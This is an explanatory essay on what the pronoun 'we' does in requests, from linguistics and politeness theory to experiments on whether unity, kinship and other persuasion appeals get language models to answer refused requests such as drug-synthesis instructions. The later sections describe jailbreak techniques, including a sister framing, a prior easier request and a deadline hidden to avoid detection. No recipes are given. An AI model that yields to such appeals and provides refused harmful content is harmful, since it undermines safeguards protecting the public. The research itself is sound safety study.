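# Saying "we" to AI models, and AI models saying "we": effects on compliance and on the sense of shared goals

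## What does "we" say, and whom does it include?

A person asking an AI model for something can write "I need you to do this" or "we need to get this done", and AI models that send requests to one another have the same choice. "We" implies that the two parties share something, such as a team, a purpose or an agreement, and researchers have begun to test whether claims of that kind make models comply more often. Chatbots also say "we" to their users, which raises a related question. Most of the concepts come from linguists and philosophers, who studied how people use "we" with each other long before this research began.

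Suppose a report is due on Friday. In "I need you to finish the report", the speaker has the need, the listener does the work, and the speaker has already made the decision. "Could you finish the report?" still gives the work to the listener, but it is literally a question about ability, and the listener can answer no. "We need to finish the report" is vaguer about all three. The work might fall to both people or to one of them, and the benefit appears to be joint. Nobody in particular seems to have made the decision, because "need" makes the deadline sound like a fact about the situation. If the speaker is the listener's manager, the listener will probably do the writing.

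### Inclusive and exclusive "we"

Linguists call "we" inclusive when it includes the listener and exclusive when it doesn't. "We should eat before the film" is usually inclusive, while "we'll call you when your car is ready" is exclusive. English uses the same word for both, but Indonesian uses *kita* for the speaker and the listener together, and *kami* for the speaker and others without the listener. Cysouw, in *Inclusive/Exclusive Distinction in Independent Pronouns*, counted 63 languages in a sample of 200 with separate words for the two meanings, and five more with a special word for the inclusive only. No European language makes the distinction. The Dominican friar Domingo de Santo Tomás published the first known description of it in 1560, in a grammar of Quechua, the language of the Incas.

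Even speakers who have both words do not always explain the difference as one of including the listener. Ismail, Pranata and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and usage of the pronouns kami and kita*, interviewed ten people in Yogyakarta, and only three explained it that way. Several others heard *kami* as formal and *kita* as informal, and some thought the choice depended on how many people were involved. Ismail and colleagues treat these answers as mistakes. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common such views are, and people often use words correctly even when they explain them badly. For example, a land-title registrar who thought the choice depended on number gave a standard example of exclusive "we" by quoting what the office tells a client, *sudah kami kerjakan* ("we have already done it").

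"We" can also be institutional, with one person speaking for an organisation, as businesses often do when addressing customers. *Constructing Collectivity*, a volume of linguistic studies of "we", has a chapter by Martina Temmerman on a Flemish women's magazine, with the line "We've chosen the nicest shades for you!" in its title. The "you" puts the reader outside the group that did the choosing. "We" can also mean people in general, as in "we all make mistakes". This use includes the listener, though it is less clear whether it does so when the listener is an AI model.

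"We" can also mean "you". Du Bois (2009), in *Wir bleiben Kanzlerin*, collected several varieties of this use in English and German, many of them overheard. A boss tells an employee, "We should finish that report by next week." A mother tells a child, in German, that "we" are not going to do that now. A carer asks a patient whether "we" have failed to take our pills again today. Du Bois reports, citing an auditor of homes for the elderly, that German nursing schools teach trainees to avoid this last use because it sounds like talking to a child. Speakers also use "we" to mean "I", as when a musician says modestly of a solo effort, "We made the song in 2007."

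English speakers have to work out from context which of these a given "we" is. *When “We Believe That…* (2020) points out that the people one speaker means by "we" can vary within a single stretch of talk. A message might use "we" for the company at the start and for the company and the reader at the end, though the word stays the same.

### Politeness, and presuming too much

*Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) gives the best-known explanation of why a manager would say "we" about somebody else's job. Its theory starts from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish to be liked and to have others approve of what one wants, while negative face is the wish to act without interference. A request threatens negative face because it tries to direct what the listener does next.

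A speaker who wants something can ask bluntly ("Pass me the hammer"), hint, drop the request, or soften it. Negative politeness softens a request by admitting the imposition and keeping it small, with phrases like "could you" or "I'm sorry to ask". Positive politeness treats the listener as a friend who wants the same things as the speaker. Brown and Levinson list including both parties in the activity, as an inclusive "we" does, among the positive strategies, along with others that present speaker and listener as cooperators. If the job is already shared, the request doesn't seem like an imposition. An exclusive "we", as in "We regret to inform you", has nearly the opposite effect. It is a negative strategy, because the plural hides the individual behind the institution and adds distance.

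The inclusive form can also presume too much. *Politeness Theory and Discourse*, a set of university lecture slides, uses the invitation "Come on, let's grab lunch next week!" This shows that the speaker likes the hearer, but it also assumes the hearer will make time. "I'm wondering if you could join us" is less warm but doesn't make that assumption. Friendly language of the first kind, called positive politeness, works best between people who know each other fairly well, and a stranger who uses it implies a closeness that does not exist. Even between flatmates, Du Bois notes, "Have we done the dishes yet?" can sound ironic or condescending depending on the tone of voice, which a typed message lacks.

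Other scholars dispute how far the theory reaches. Locher and Watts (2005) argue that it deals only with softening threats to face, which is a narrower subject than politeness. Haugh, in *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness*, reports a long-standing objection that negative face, with its stress on personal autonomy, does not suit Japanese. An inclusive "we" also does not signal friendliness everywhere. Speakers of Ainu, an indigenous language of Japan, have used it to address the head of a village or family with deference. German speakers use the boss's kind of "we" less than English speakers do, and Du Bois warns that a German listener may not notice that it contains a request. The theory also covers only how a request comes across, and experiments are needed to find out how often people comply.

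### Membership, goal and commitment

A speaker who uses an inclusive "we" can be claiming at least three different things. Common membership means belonging to the same group, such as a family, profession or team. A common goal means wanting the same outcome. A joint commitment is an agreement to bring about that outcome together, which makes each party answerable to the other.

Any of these can hold without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a physics student in the United States whose funding exists because the government wants to win the space race. The student belongs to the country but does not care about the race. In an example from the philosopher John Searle, strangers in a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. They want the same thing but are not acting together, as a dance troupe would be if it performed the same movements.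 Joint action does not require a shared motive either, since legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even when each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable.

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains what the dancers have as ordinary individual intentions that interlock, without any group mind. Two housemates share an intention to paint the house if each intends that they paint it, each means to act partly because of the other's intention, and each intends that their detailed plans fit together. If one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, and neither will adjust, they do not share the intention, even though both would say "we're painting the house". In the lecture *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman argues that people's existing ability to plan their own activities over time, with a few additions, is enough for shared intention.

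Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, limits his account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. It covers a duet or friends out walking, but not an orchestra with a conductor or a school trip led by a teacher. It also excludes a manager's "we", and probably a user's "we" to an assistant trained to follow instructions.

David Velleman objected to Bratman that people can intend only what they think is theirs to settle, and one person cannot settle what two people do. Bratman replied that a person can intend something that depends on someone else if it is reasonable to predict that the other will go along, much as a person can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if the forecast is good. On that view, someone who makes a request by saying "we're finishing this tonight" may be sincere, but they are predicting what the listener will do,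 and the listener has not yet agreed.

Margaret Gilbert, Bratman's main rival on this question, requires more than interlocking intentions. She argues that a joint commitment begins only when each party has openly expressed readiness, and ends only when all of them agree to end it. In her example, Jack and Sue are out walking together, and Jack strides ahead so fast that Sue cannot keep up. Sue has a right to rebuke Jack that she would not have against a stranger on the same path. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert tests accounts of shared intention by whether they can explain Jack's obligation to Sue, which accounts built from personal intentions, like Bratman's, struggle to do. *Shared Intentionality*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives a minimal example of an exchange that creates such a commitment, in which one person asks "Want to X?" and the other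 answers "Sure".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers find Gilbert's conditions too strong, especially the rule that nobody may withdraw alone. Some also suspect that her account is circular, because expressing readiness to one another already looks like something people do together. Bratman accepts that obligations usually accompany shared intentions but denies that they are essential. He argues that if two men raid a village together, the lazier one surely owes the other no effort at plunder. Gilbert replies that the lazier raider does owe that effort, but that the obligation is not moral.

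The dispute matters less for a request that opens a conversation. When a speaker begins with "we need to finish the report", nobody has agreed to anything yet, so there is no joint commitment by Gilbert's standard and at most half of a shared intention by Bratman's. The speaker has nonetheless talked as if the agreement were in place, and a listener who does not want the job has to dispute the "we" before refusing the work. Saying no can then look like breaking an agreement, as Jack does when he walks off ahead of Sue, whereas saying no to "could you?" only answers a question.

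### Models, prompts and compliance

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one word at a time. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, describe it as essentially a vast table of fixed numbers, on which computer chips carry out billions of arithmetic operations for each word. Developers first train the program to predict the next word in enormous collections of books, web pages and social media posts. They then train it to follow explicit instructions, and finally adjust it towards the answers that people prefer. In that last stage, according to Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, human annotators reward responses that feel polite, helpful and cooperative. The training text contains many requests in which people say "we", often with the replies.

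A prompt is the text that someone gives a model. Many applications use two kinds: a system prompt, which sets the model's role and standing instructions and which the user usually can't see, and a user prompt, which contains the current request. In an experiment in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), the system prompt told the model to persuade others by stressing how widely people accept its view, and the user prompt merely asked it to continue chatting on a topic. Either kind of prompt can include a claim of shared identity. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents often work alongside other models, so the "user" who says "we" to an agent may itself be a model.

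Compliance means that the model does what the request asks. A model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a prompt once and accept it the next time. Researchers therefore repeat each prompt many times and report the share of responses that comply. In 2025, Meincke and colleagues ran 1,000 conversations for each version of a prompt, using requests that the model often refuses, such as insulting the user or explaining how to make a regulated drug. A prompt that gets a model to answer a request it is trained to refuse is called a jailbreak.

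A second language model usually grades the answers. In 2025 it marked each one yes or no. Newer models often give partial answers, so in 2026 Meincke and colleagues added a middle grade for answers that name the chemicals but leave out quantities or temperatures. The grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters, which is good but imperfect agreement. Compliance rates therefore depend somewhat on what the researchers counted as compliance, and rates from the two scales are not directly comparable.

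A compliance rate is hard to interpret without a matched control, a prompt of similar length, tone and content that lacks only the feature being tested. To test authority, Meincke and colleagues had the user say that Andrew Ng, a famous AI developer, had promised that the model would help. In the control, the promise came from Jim Smith, who knew nothing about AI. Pronouns are harder to match because replacing "I need you to" with "we need to" also changes who has the need and who is supposed to act.

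Robert Cialdini, a psychologist and co-author of both studies, added "unity" to six earlier principles of persuasion in his book *Pre-Suasion*. The business writer Roger Dooley summarises unity as the perception of a shared identity, with family as the ultimate case. A unity appeal is a request that relies on such an identity, whether or not it uses the word "we". It differs from a shared-goal claim, which states only that the speaker and listener want the same outcome.

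## Does "we" make people more willing to comply?

Politeness theory predicts that people will resist "we need to finish the report" less than "I need you to finish it". A simple, direct test would be to randomly assign a few hundred people to each sentence and count how many do the work. Most of the best-known studies of "we" instead measured how much people liked a word, a relationship or a brand. The few that recorded behaviour either did not assign the pronoun at random or did not involve a request. Taken together, the results suggest that an inclusive "we" can make people feel warmer towards a speaker, at least under some conditions, but it is mostly unknown whether that warmth makes them more likely to comply.

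### Liking and closeness

People seem to like the word "we" itself. Perdue, Dovidio and colleagues (1990), in *Us and Them*, gave 23 students what looked like a test of verbal skill. On each of 108 trials, students saw a real word beside a nonsense syllable and pressed a key to show which was real. For half the students, the syllable *xeh* always appeared beside "us", "we" or "ours", and *yof* beside "them", "they" or "theirs". The other half saw the reverse. No student noticed the pattern, but afterwards they rated the syllable paired with "we" words as more pleasant. On a scale where 0 is a student's own average rating and 1 is one standard deviation above it, that syllable scored 0.68, the one paired with "they" words scored −0.35, and syllables paired with other pronouns, such as "he" and "mine", scored −0.08.

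In a second experiment, with 30 students, a pronoun flashed for about a twentieth of a second before an adjective such as "helpful" or "clumsy" replaced it. Students took 1,020 milliseconds to classify positive adjectives after "we" words and 1,108 after "they" words, though none reported seeing a pronoun. A third experiment, with 32 students, added a meaningless "xxx" for comparison. Students classified positive words in 747 milliseconds after "we", 810 after "they" and 804 after "xxx". Since "they" was no worse than random letters, the advantage came from "we". In a later experiment, people again liked syllables more after seeing them with "we" words, and also found them more familiar.

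These samples were small, and a pronoun alone on a screen has no speaker, so it is neither inclusive nor exclusive. Earlier research on how people talk about each other had found that those in close relationships use more plural pronouns, but that could simply be how close people talk. In *Language and interpersonal cognition*, Fitzsimons and Kay (2004) varied the pronouns in four studies and found that the wording could make people see a relationship, their own or someone else's, as closer and better.

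That is better evidence for the politeness account, because this "we" refers to actual people. But it is still evidence about perception, and people can feel close to someone without complying with their requests. Experiments on group membership, such as those Abrams and colleagues ran on conformity in 1990, don't show whether "we" increases compliance either, because telling people they belong to a group is different from saying "we" to them.

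### When a company says "we"

Some of the most detailed research on "we" comes from customer service, where the word does worse than "I". In *(I’m) Happy to Help (You)*, Packard, Moore and McFerran (2018) showed 67 service managers and 179 staff two replies to the same customer, "We are happy to help answer this question" and "I am happy to help answer this question". About 92% of the managers and 88% of the staff preferred "we". The researchers then sent invented queries to 40 large online retailers. Every reply contained "we", and fewer than half contained "I". People use "I" much more and "we" much less in ordinary speech and writing.

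Customers preferred "I". In one experiment, 211 Canadian students read real replies from six of the retailers, either as written or with "I" in place of "we" wherever the meaning allowed. ("We do not offer international shipping" kept its "we" because the employee doesn't own the company.) On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction was 4.48 with "we" and 5.32 with "I", and average intention to buy from the company was 4.40 and 5.07. Satisfaction was higher with "I" for all six retailers.

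This could mean that "I" helps or that "we" hurts, so the next experiment added a reply with no pronoun ("Happy to help!"). On a combined measure of satisfaction and intention to buy, the 159 American participants averaged 5.19 after the "I" reply, 4.38 after the reply without a pronoun, and 4.01 after the "we" reply. The difference between "we" and no pronoun was not statistically significant, and Packard and colleagues conclude that "I" helps and "we" has no effect. But only about 50 people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest harm from "we".

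Packard and colleagues also analyzed 1,277 email exchanges from 2004 between an online retailer and its customers, along with each customer's spending in the 90 days before and after. A 10% increase in employees' use of "I" was associated with 0.8% more spending, while "we" had no detectable relationship with spending. The data are observational, so employees who say "I" more may simply be better at the job, although the result held after the researchers controlled for earlier spending and for the topic and difficulty of the query.

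Their explanation is that customers who read "I will take care of that right away" know a particular person has taken responsibility for the problem, whereas "we" could mean anyone at the company. Participants who read "I" rated the employee as more empathetic and more active on their behalf, and those ratings statistically accounted for much of the benefit.

Another experiment tested the explanation more directly. Students imagined shopping for jeans with help from a salesperson they had met before, and "I" again scored higher than "we" (6.04 against 5.57). For other students, the description added that she understood their tastes and went out of her way to help. The advantage of "I" disappeared in this group (5.96 against 6.09 for "we"), presumably because these students already had better evidence that she cared.

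Almost every "we" in this research was exclusive, meaning that it did not include the customer. Independent judges classified every "we" in the 40 retailers' replies as exclusive, and 98% of a sample from the 2004 emails. Packard and colleagues suggest that a "we" that included the customer might work better, but they did not test this.

The employees were also answering requests, not making them. Someone who says "I'll fix it" is about to do the work, unlike someone who says "I need you to", so the benefit of "I" may not carry over to requests. Another result is slightly more relevant to requests, because it suggests that people do seem to notice who ends up with the work. Among 451 Americans, a reply that left the customer to act ("you can look into the account") scored 4.41, against 4.88 for one in which the company would apparently act ("your account can be looked into").

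### Leaders, rank and "we"

Politicians, unlike service staff, want something from their listeners. In *Power through 'Us'*, Steffens and Haslam (2013) counted pronouns in 84 campaign speeches by the leaders of Australia's two main parties for federal elections from 1901 to 2010. In 33 of the 41 elections with usable speeches from both sides, the winner said "we" and "us" more often. Winners used one of these words every 79 words on average, and losers every 136. An extra 63 uses in a speech was associated with about 2.2 times the odds of winning, with a wide 95% confidence interval (1.2 to 4.1). How often leaders said "I" and "me" did not predict who won.

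Steffens and Haslam think that leaders win support partly by speaking for a group they share with their followers. They accept that support may also come first, since leaders who sense that voters support them may feel more entitled to speak for those voters.

Their breakdown of whom each "we" meant suggests another explanation, which is that the winners were often already in office. "We" meaning the speaker's party made up 46% of all uses, and winners and losers used it almost equally (1,891 times against 1,857). Winners used "we" to mean the government 1,670 times, against 389 for losers, and this difference accounts for about two thirds of the winners' overall lead. A sitting prime minister can say "we have fulfilled the fundamental pledge", as Bob Hawke did in 1984, much more easily than an opponent can, and Australian voters have usually re-elected their governments. The statistical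 models adjust for the length of the speech and the party's ideology, but not for who held office. Winners also said "we" more often about the nation (1,337 against 798), which is the use that most clearly includes the voter, but that difference makes up less than a third of their lead.

Pronoun use varies with rank in ordinary conversation too. *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies* (Kacewicz, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2014) describes five studies of language and status in small groups. People of higher status said "I" less and "we" more, as The American Scholar's *The Powerless I* reports. The pattern appeared face to face and in writing, including in emails between a professor and a student. It also appeared when the researchers manipulated status themselves, which suggests that rank affects how people talk, not only the reverse. Kacewicz and colleagues think this is because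 people of higher rank attend more to others and less to themselves. *The language of power* (Körner, Overbeck and colleagues, 2024) still describes the published evidence on power and word use as only initial.

"We" would affect compliance if listeners took it as a sign of rank. Körner and colleagues found that strangers can judge rank from short self-descriptions. They asked 105 readers in one study and 202 in another how powerful the writers were, and the answers agreed well with the writers' own judgements. Tentative words such as "maybe" were one cue to a weaker sense of power. "We" could be a cue to a stronger one, but the evidence so far is mainly about who says it rather than how listeners interpret it.

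A high-ranking speaker's "we" need not be friendly, either. Liu (2022) argues that authoritarian leaders say "I" less and "we" more as they consolidate personal power, because "we" presents them as speaking for the population. An employee who complies when a boss says "we need to" might have complied just as readily with "I need you to." To separate the effects of solidarity and authority, an experiment would have to vary the speaker's rank and the pronoun independently.

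### Friendly wording and small favours

*Using Short Language Cues to Build Trust in Credit Counselors*, from the Center for Advanced Hindsight, describes a field experiment on whether friendlier wording changes what people do. It did not test "we". The participants were 1,026 people who phoned a credit counselling agency. Some counsellors learned to say that they knew how the caller felt and that other clients had found a particular approach successful, while the rest carried on as usual. The trained counsellors' callers gave more personal information. The share of callers who started a survey afterwards also differed significantly between the groups, which the researchers took as a sign of greater trust because they regarded the survey as a small favour. But the trained counsellors' callers were no more likely to finish the counselling session, and the researchers wondered whether completion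 had a natural ceiling of around 70%.

In a second experiment, some counsellors opened the call with a spoken agreement about how they would treat the caller and what they expected in return. Fewer of their callers started the survey, and fewer were willing to share personal information. The agreement was closer to the joint commitment Gilbert describes than a pronoun is, yet it seems to have made people less cooperative. The researchers suggest that contracts can damage personal trust, or that the script made the counsellors uncomfortable.

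### When "we" helps and when it backfires

An inclusive "we" is most likely to help when the listener already accepts the relationship it implies. *We Are Not the Same as You and I* (Sela, Wheeler and Sarial-Abi, 2012) reports four experiments on how real companies address people. In one, which Krakovsky (2012) describes, participants read what they believed was a Wells Fargo advertisement. One version said "Together, we make whatever decisions necessary", another replaced "we" with "you and Wells Fargo", and a third mentioned only the bank. The first two versions refer to the same two parties, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the pronoun. Customers rated the bank highest after reading "we", but the wording made no difference among non-customers. An experiment with a credit union produced the same pattern.

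The non-customers had not been paying much attention. In another experiment, the researchers made people think harder about the message by telling them they were part of a small group whose opinions mattered. Non-customers then liked a brand more after reading "you and" the brand than after reading "we". Even existing customers of the health insurer Aetna responded better to "you and Aetna" than to "we", apparently because people expect closeness from a neighbourhood bank but see health insurers as adversaries. A "we" that did not fit the relationship made the company seem less trustworthy.

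The effect also depends on which word "we" replaces. Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala compared it with "you" in disagreements, in research with 2,751 participants that Columbia Business School summarises. A political speech about lowering the drinking age was more persuasive with "we". In a workplace scenario, participants were more willing to deal again with a colleague whose criticism used "we". Participants who moderated an online group were less likely to remove comments on immigration and abortion if the comments used "we". When the message was supportive, speakers seemed equally open-minded with either pronoun.

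Hussein and Tormala also analysed 272,172 political comments on Reddit. According to Gelfand's *Yes “We” Can* (2023), comments with "you" were more likely to be removed by moderation and comments with "we" were less likely to be, though this is only a correlation.

Deciding to remove a comment is closer to behaviour than rating a bank is. But the results may reflect the effect of "you" more than that of "we", since Hussein and Tormala's explanation is that "you" sounds like an accusation in the middle of an argument. *What authors can learn from a new study on “you” vs. “we” pronouns* quotes a critical message that includes "you kept making errors along the way that delayed the project". Changing "you" to "we" there makes the sentence gentler but also spreads the blame, so the two versions make different claims about who was at fault. The article adds that advice written with "we" throughout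 will eventually annoy readers who do not share the fault and wonder "why are you assuming I have this problem?"

None of these experiments tested a request like "we need to finish the report", so applying them to it takes some guesswork. Between two colleagues who both see the project as theirs, it may help a little, and it should certainly be received better than "you still haven't finished the report". It will probably make no difference to someone skimming their messages. It may lose some trust if it comes from a stranger, or from a manager whose staff see management as the other side. When someone is offering to do the work, "I'll finish it" is clearer than "we'll finish it", which doesn't specify who will do it.

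## Do claims of a shared bond get models to answer requests they usually refuse?

Researchers who test persuasion on models usually choose requests that developers have trained the model to refuse, because persuasion can't have a visible effect if the model already says yes. In one large experiment, models gave forbidden answers about twice as often when the prompt presented the person asking as a sister as when it presented her as a stranger, so a claimed relationship can make a difference. But neither version of the prompt used the word "we", and the result is weaker evidence about shared identity than it first appears.

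### A sister and a stranger

Meincke and colleagues ran that experiment in 2026 at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. Every conversation included a request for help making a regulated substance. To avoid hand-picking easy cases, the researchers started from the US government's lists of controlled drugs and chemicals, grouped the entries by type and tested every candidate. They then drew one substance from each of six types, using only those that the models sometimes refused to help make and sometimes explained.

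The researchers wrote two prompts for each of Cialdini's seven principles (authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity), one that used the principle and a matched control. They tested every prompt on three models with six substances, running 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations, or 126,000 in total.

In the test of unity, the model played a chemistry student. In the control version, a woman the student has never seen asks how to make the substance. In the other version, the student's sister asks. Pooled over all models and substances, compliance was 23% for the stranger and 45% for the sister. Only commitment had a larger effect. Compliance with the target request rose from 47% to 83% when the model had first answered an easier request of the same kind. Social proof added 19 percentage points, authority 10, scarcity 9, and liking and reciprocity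 7 each. Average compliance over all seven principles rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

These rates probably count partial answers as well as full ones. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, describes the 35.3% as compliance "in some capacity". If so, doubling the compliance rate might not double the number of usable recipes. Dolan also reports that people checked the automatic grader on a random sample of 70 conversations. The grades matched well overall, but the sample had only about ten conversations for each principle, too few to reveal an error that affects only the unity prompts.

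Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The sister therefore got more help than the stranger from each of the three models, though the size of the increase varied. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% for one of the substances. That 60-point increase is far from typical. The average increase across the 18 pairs of model and substance was 22 points, so the other 17 pairs must have averaged about 20.

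### Why the effect was larger in 2025

The 2026 experiment followed one on GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older OpenAI model that does not reason before answering. Meincke and colleagues now call that earlier study preliminary. It used 28,000 conversations, half with a request for an insult and half with a request for a drug recipe. Average compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%, which the researchers estimate is about ten times the typical effect in social science experiments.

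Meincke and colleagues used a different unity prompt in 2025. In both versions, the user told the model that few people understood them. In one version, the user added that the model did understand them and that they felt the two of them were family. With this addition, compliance rose from 2.1% to 46.5% for the insult request and from 29.6% to 54.2% for the drug request.

Persuasion as a whole thus added about 39 points in 2025 and 16 in 2026. Meincke and colleagues give two reasons for the smaller effect in 2026: the earlier model was smaller and was not a reasoning model, and an insult is an easier request than a controlled substance. The second reason cannot explain much of the difference, because persuasion had almost the same effect on GPT-4o mini for the drug request (38 points) as for the insult (39).

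The choice of model seems to matter more. In a pilot reported with the 2025 study, Meincke and colleagues tested the same kinds of prompt on GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o mini, using four insults and three drugs. In 12 of the 49 comparisons, GPT-4o always complied even without persuasion, and in ten it never complied. In the other 27 comparisons, which covered 54,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance only from 23% to 33%. Nearly all of that increase came from the insults, and for drugs persuasion added less than two percentage points.

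The prompts that worked on GPT-4o mini hardly worked on GPT-4o when the request was for a drug, while the 2026 prompts had a clear effect on three newer models. This may be partly because the researchers chose substances for which the newer models sometimes answered and sometimes refused. They had also rewritten the prompts. Newer models sometimes detected flattery and mentioned it in their reasoning. Lennart Meincke and Dan Shapiro, two of the researchers, told Dolan that compliance rates "plummet" when a model detects a tactic. The researchers hid a deadline in a long list of dull technical information to create time pressure without the model detecting the tactic.

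The scene with the sister is also subtler than telling a chatbot that it feels like family. The 2026 figures therefore apply to appeals that experienced researchers had adapted to the models of the time. A user who just announces a bond might succeed less often, or might even make the model more likely to refuse.

### What a plain question gets

A matched control can itself affect how often models comply. In both studies, the control for the commitment principle was only the request, with no story around it. Its compliance rate therefore gives a rough baseline, without any attempt at influence, to compare with the unity prompts.

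| Request | Plain question | Unity control | Unity appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult (2025) | 18.8% | 2.1% | 46.5% |
| Drug recipe (2025) | 0.7% | 29.6% | 54.2% |
| Six regulated substances (2026) | 47% | 23% | 45% |

In 2026, models gave the sister no more help than they gave a plain question, and they gave the stranger half as much. This suggests another reading of the main unity result. A request from an unknown woman may have looked suspicious, and making her a sister may have removed that suspicion without earning any extra help.

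The 2025 results support unity better, since the family claim got more compliance than the plain question for both requests. But the control results are odd here too. The control's opening, in which the user feels misunderstood and asks for a favour, doesn't claim a bond. Yet with that opening, compliance with the drug request rose from under 1% to nearly 30%, a larger increase than the family claim then added. Compliance with the insult request fell from 18.8% to 2.1%. GPT-4o mini's sample reply to the opening is sympathetic, which presumably makes the model less likely to call the user a jerk.

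Meincke and colleagues did not design these conditions for comparison with one another, and the plain question in 2026 also lacks the student role, so the table is suggestive at best. Still, it covers the same models and requests, and the other controls show a similar pattern. In 2026, compliance in the seven control conditions ranged from 19% to 57%, although none was meant to persuade. This 38-point range is larger than the effect of any of the seven principles.

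### From "sister" to "we"

Replacing a stranger with a sister changes more than group membership. The student also knows the sister, probably trusts her, and has some idea of what she might do with the answer. Any of these could explain the difference. An experiment could begin to separate them by adding a neighbour the student has known for ten years and a half-sister the student has never met. If the version with the neighbour got answers as often as the version with the sister, familiarity would be the likelier explanation.

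The 2026 prompt also differs from an ordinary request because the bond is between two characters, not between the user and the model. The scene presents the kinship as fact and nothing in the prompt casts doubt on it, so a model that plays the student convincingly will write what a student might tell a sister. Typing "we need to get this done" to an assistant is a weaker appeal, because the assistant can treat the "we" as presumptuous. In the experiments with bank customers, "we" helped when the reader already had the relationship it implied.

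The 2025 prompt comes closer to that situation because the user spoke to the model directly, claimed a bond with it, and used "we" in calling the two of them family. But the prompt also praised the model for understanding the user, so it appealed to liking as well as unity. In the liking condition, praise with no claim of kinship raised compliance with the insult request from 28.3% to 49.6%, so part of the unity effect could have come from the praise.

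Neither study tested a claim of a shared goal. The sister wants to know how to make something, but nothing suggests that the student wants it made. The results therefore cannot show whether a model complies more when a user presents the outcome as a goal the two share, as in "we need to finish the report".

Requests that models refuse are also an unusual test of claims of a shared bond. A model will nearly always help with a report, however the user asks, and wording can't raise compliance much when it is already close to 100%. A 2025 test of liking ran into this limit by accident. GPT-4o mini answered the drug request in 99.9% of the control conversations, and praise made no difference. For everyday work, the quality of the result might be a better measure than compliance. Meincke and colleagues suggest that well-meaning users could get better work out of models by treating them as a thoughtful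 manager treats a colleague, but they did not test the idea.

### Thousands of repeats, one pair of prompts

Each of the two unity rates in 2026 is based on 9,000 conversations, which makes it precise to within about one percentage point, but only for the particular stranger and sister prompts tested. If the prompt had featured a cousin, an old classmate or a fellow trade union member, the effect might have been twice as large or close to zero. More conversations using the sister prompt would not show which. To learn about claims of kinship in general, researchers would need dozens of differently worded pairs of prompts, and the number of pairs would matter more than the number of times each was repeated.

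Such details affected the results when Meincke and colleagues extended the 2025 study to three other insults and two other drugs. In those 70,000 conversations, the average effect of persuasion fell from 39 points to 28. Commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the order of the others changed between analyses. The researchers warn in both studies against using the results to rank the principles. Unity's second place in 2026 comes from seven particular pairs of prompts, all in English, and may not hold for others.

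It is also unclear which groups a model responds to as if it were a member. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if the user says that a survey of people favoured it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. Yet the 2025 social proof prompt referred to other language models, and GPT-4o mini complied with the drug request 17.5% of the time when told that 92% of them had complied, compared with 1.0% when told that 8% had. The two findings may reflect different models or different wordings. If people are the more influential group, a user who says "we humans" and an agent that says "we AIs" may not get the same response.

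### Alliances and common causes

Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025) tried many more wordings, but with weaker controls. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, they had a language model without safety training rewrite each of 520 harmful requests in seven ways, one for each of Cialdini's principles, and sent the results to six models that anyone can download. This gave them 520 different unity appeals, whereas the Wharton experiments used one at a time.

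Their published example of a unity appeal is more relevant to the use of "we" than anything in the Wharton studies. The original request is for a tool to get round government censorship. The rewritten one begins with an inclusive "we", calls for solidarity against censorship, and invites the model to help build the tool, so it claims both a shared side and a shared goal. It also justifies the request by appealing to freedom and privacy, which the original did not mention. If a model refuses the first version and accepts the second, the pronoun, the claimed alliance and the justification are all possible causes.

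Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam ranked the principles for each model by how much harmful information the answers contained. Unity came first for DeepSeek-R1, second for Phi-4, third for Llama 3 and fourth for Vicuna, Llama 2 and Gemma 3. They call such a profile a "persuasive fingerprint", comparing it to the way people's personalities affect what persuades them. On average across the six models, scarcity came out slightly ahead of social proof, and reciprocity came last. These rankings compare one kind of rewriting with another, so they don't show how much unity added to a request of similar length and tone.

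The overall success rates may also overstate the effect of persuasion. On Vicuna, success rose from 19% with the original requests to 72% with the persuasive ones. But the researchers tried each original request once and counted a persuasive attack as successful if any of seven rewritten versions worked. Seven independent tries, each with a 19% chance of success, could produce at least one success up to 78% of the time without any persuasion. The same problem affects the results for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. The increases on Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4 are more convincing because those models answered at most about 2% of the original requests. Seven plain tries could have succeeded no more than about 14% of the time, while the rewritten requests succeeded 28% to 30% of the time.

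This approach goes back to *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which lists 40 persuasion techniques drawn from decades of social science. Five of them depend on a relationship: building an alliance, paying compliments, appealing to shared values, using an existing relationship, and appealing to loyalty. Zeng and colleagues tried all 40 on GPT-3.5 with 42 harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly. They single out logical appeal and endorsement by an authority as among the most effective techniques, and neither needs a bond.

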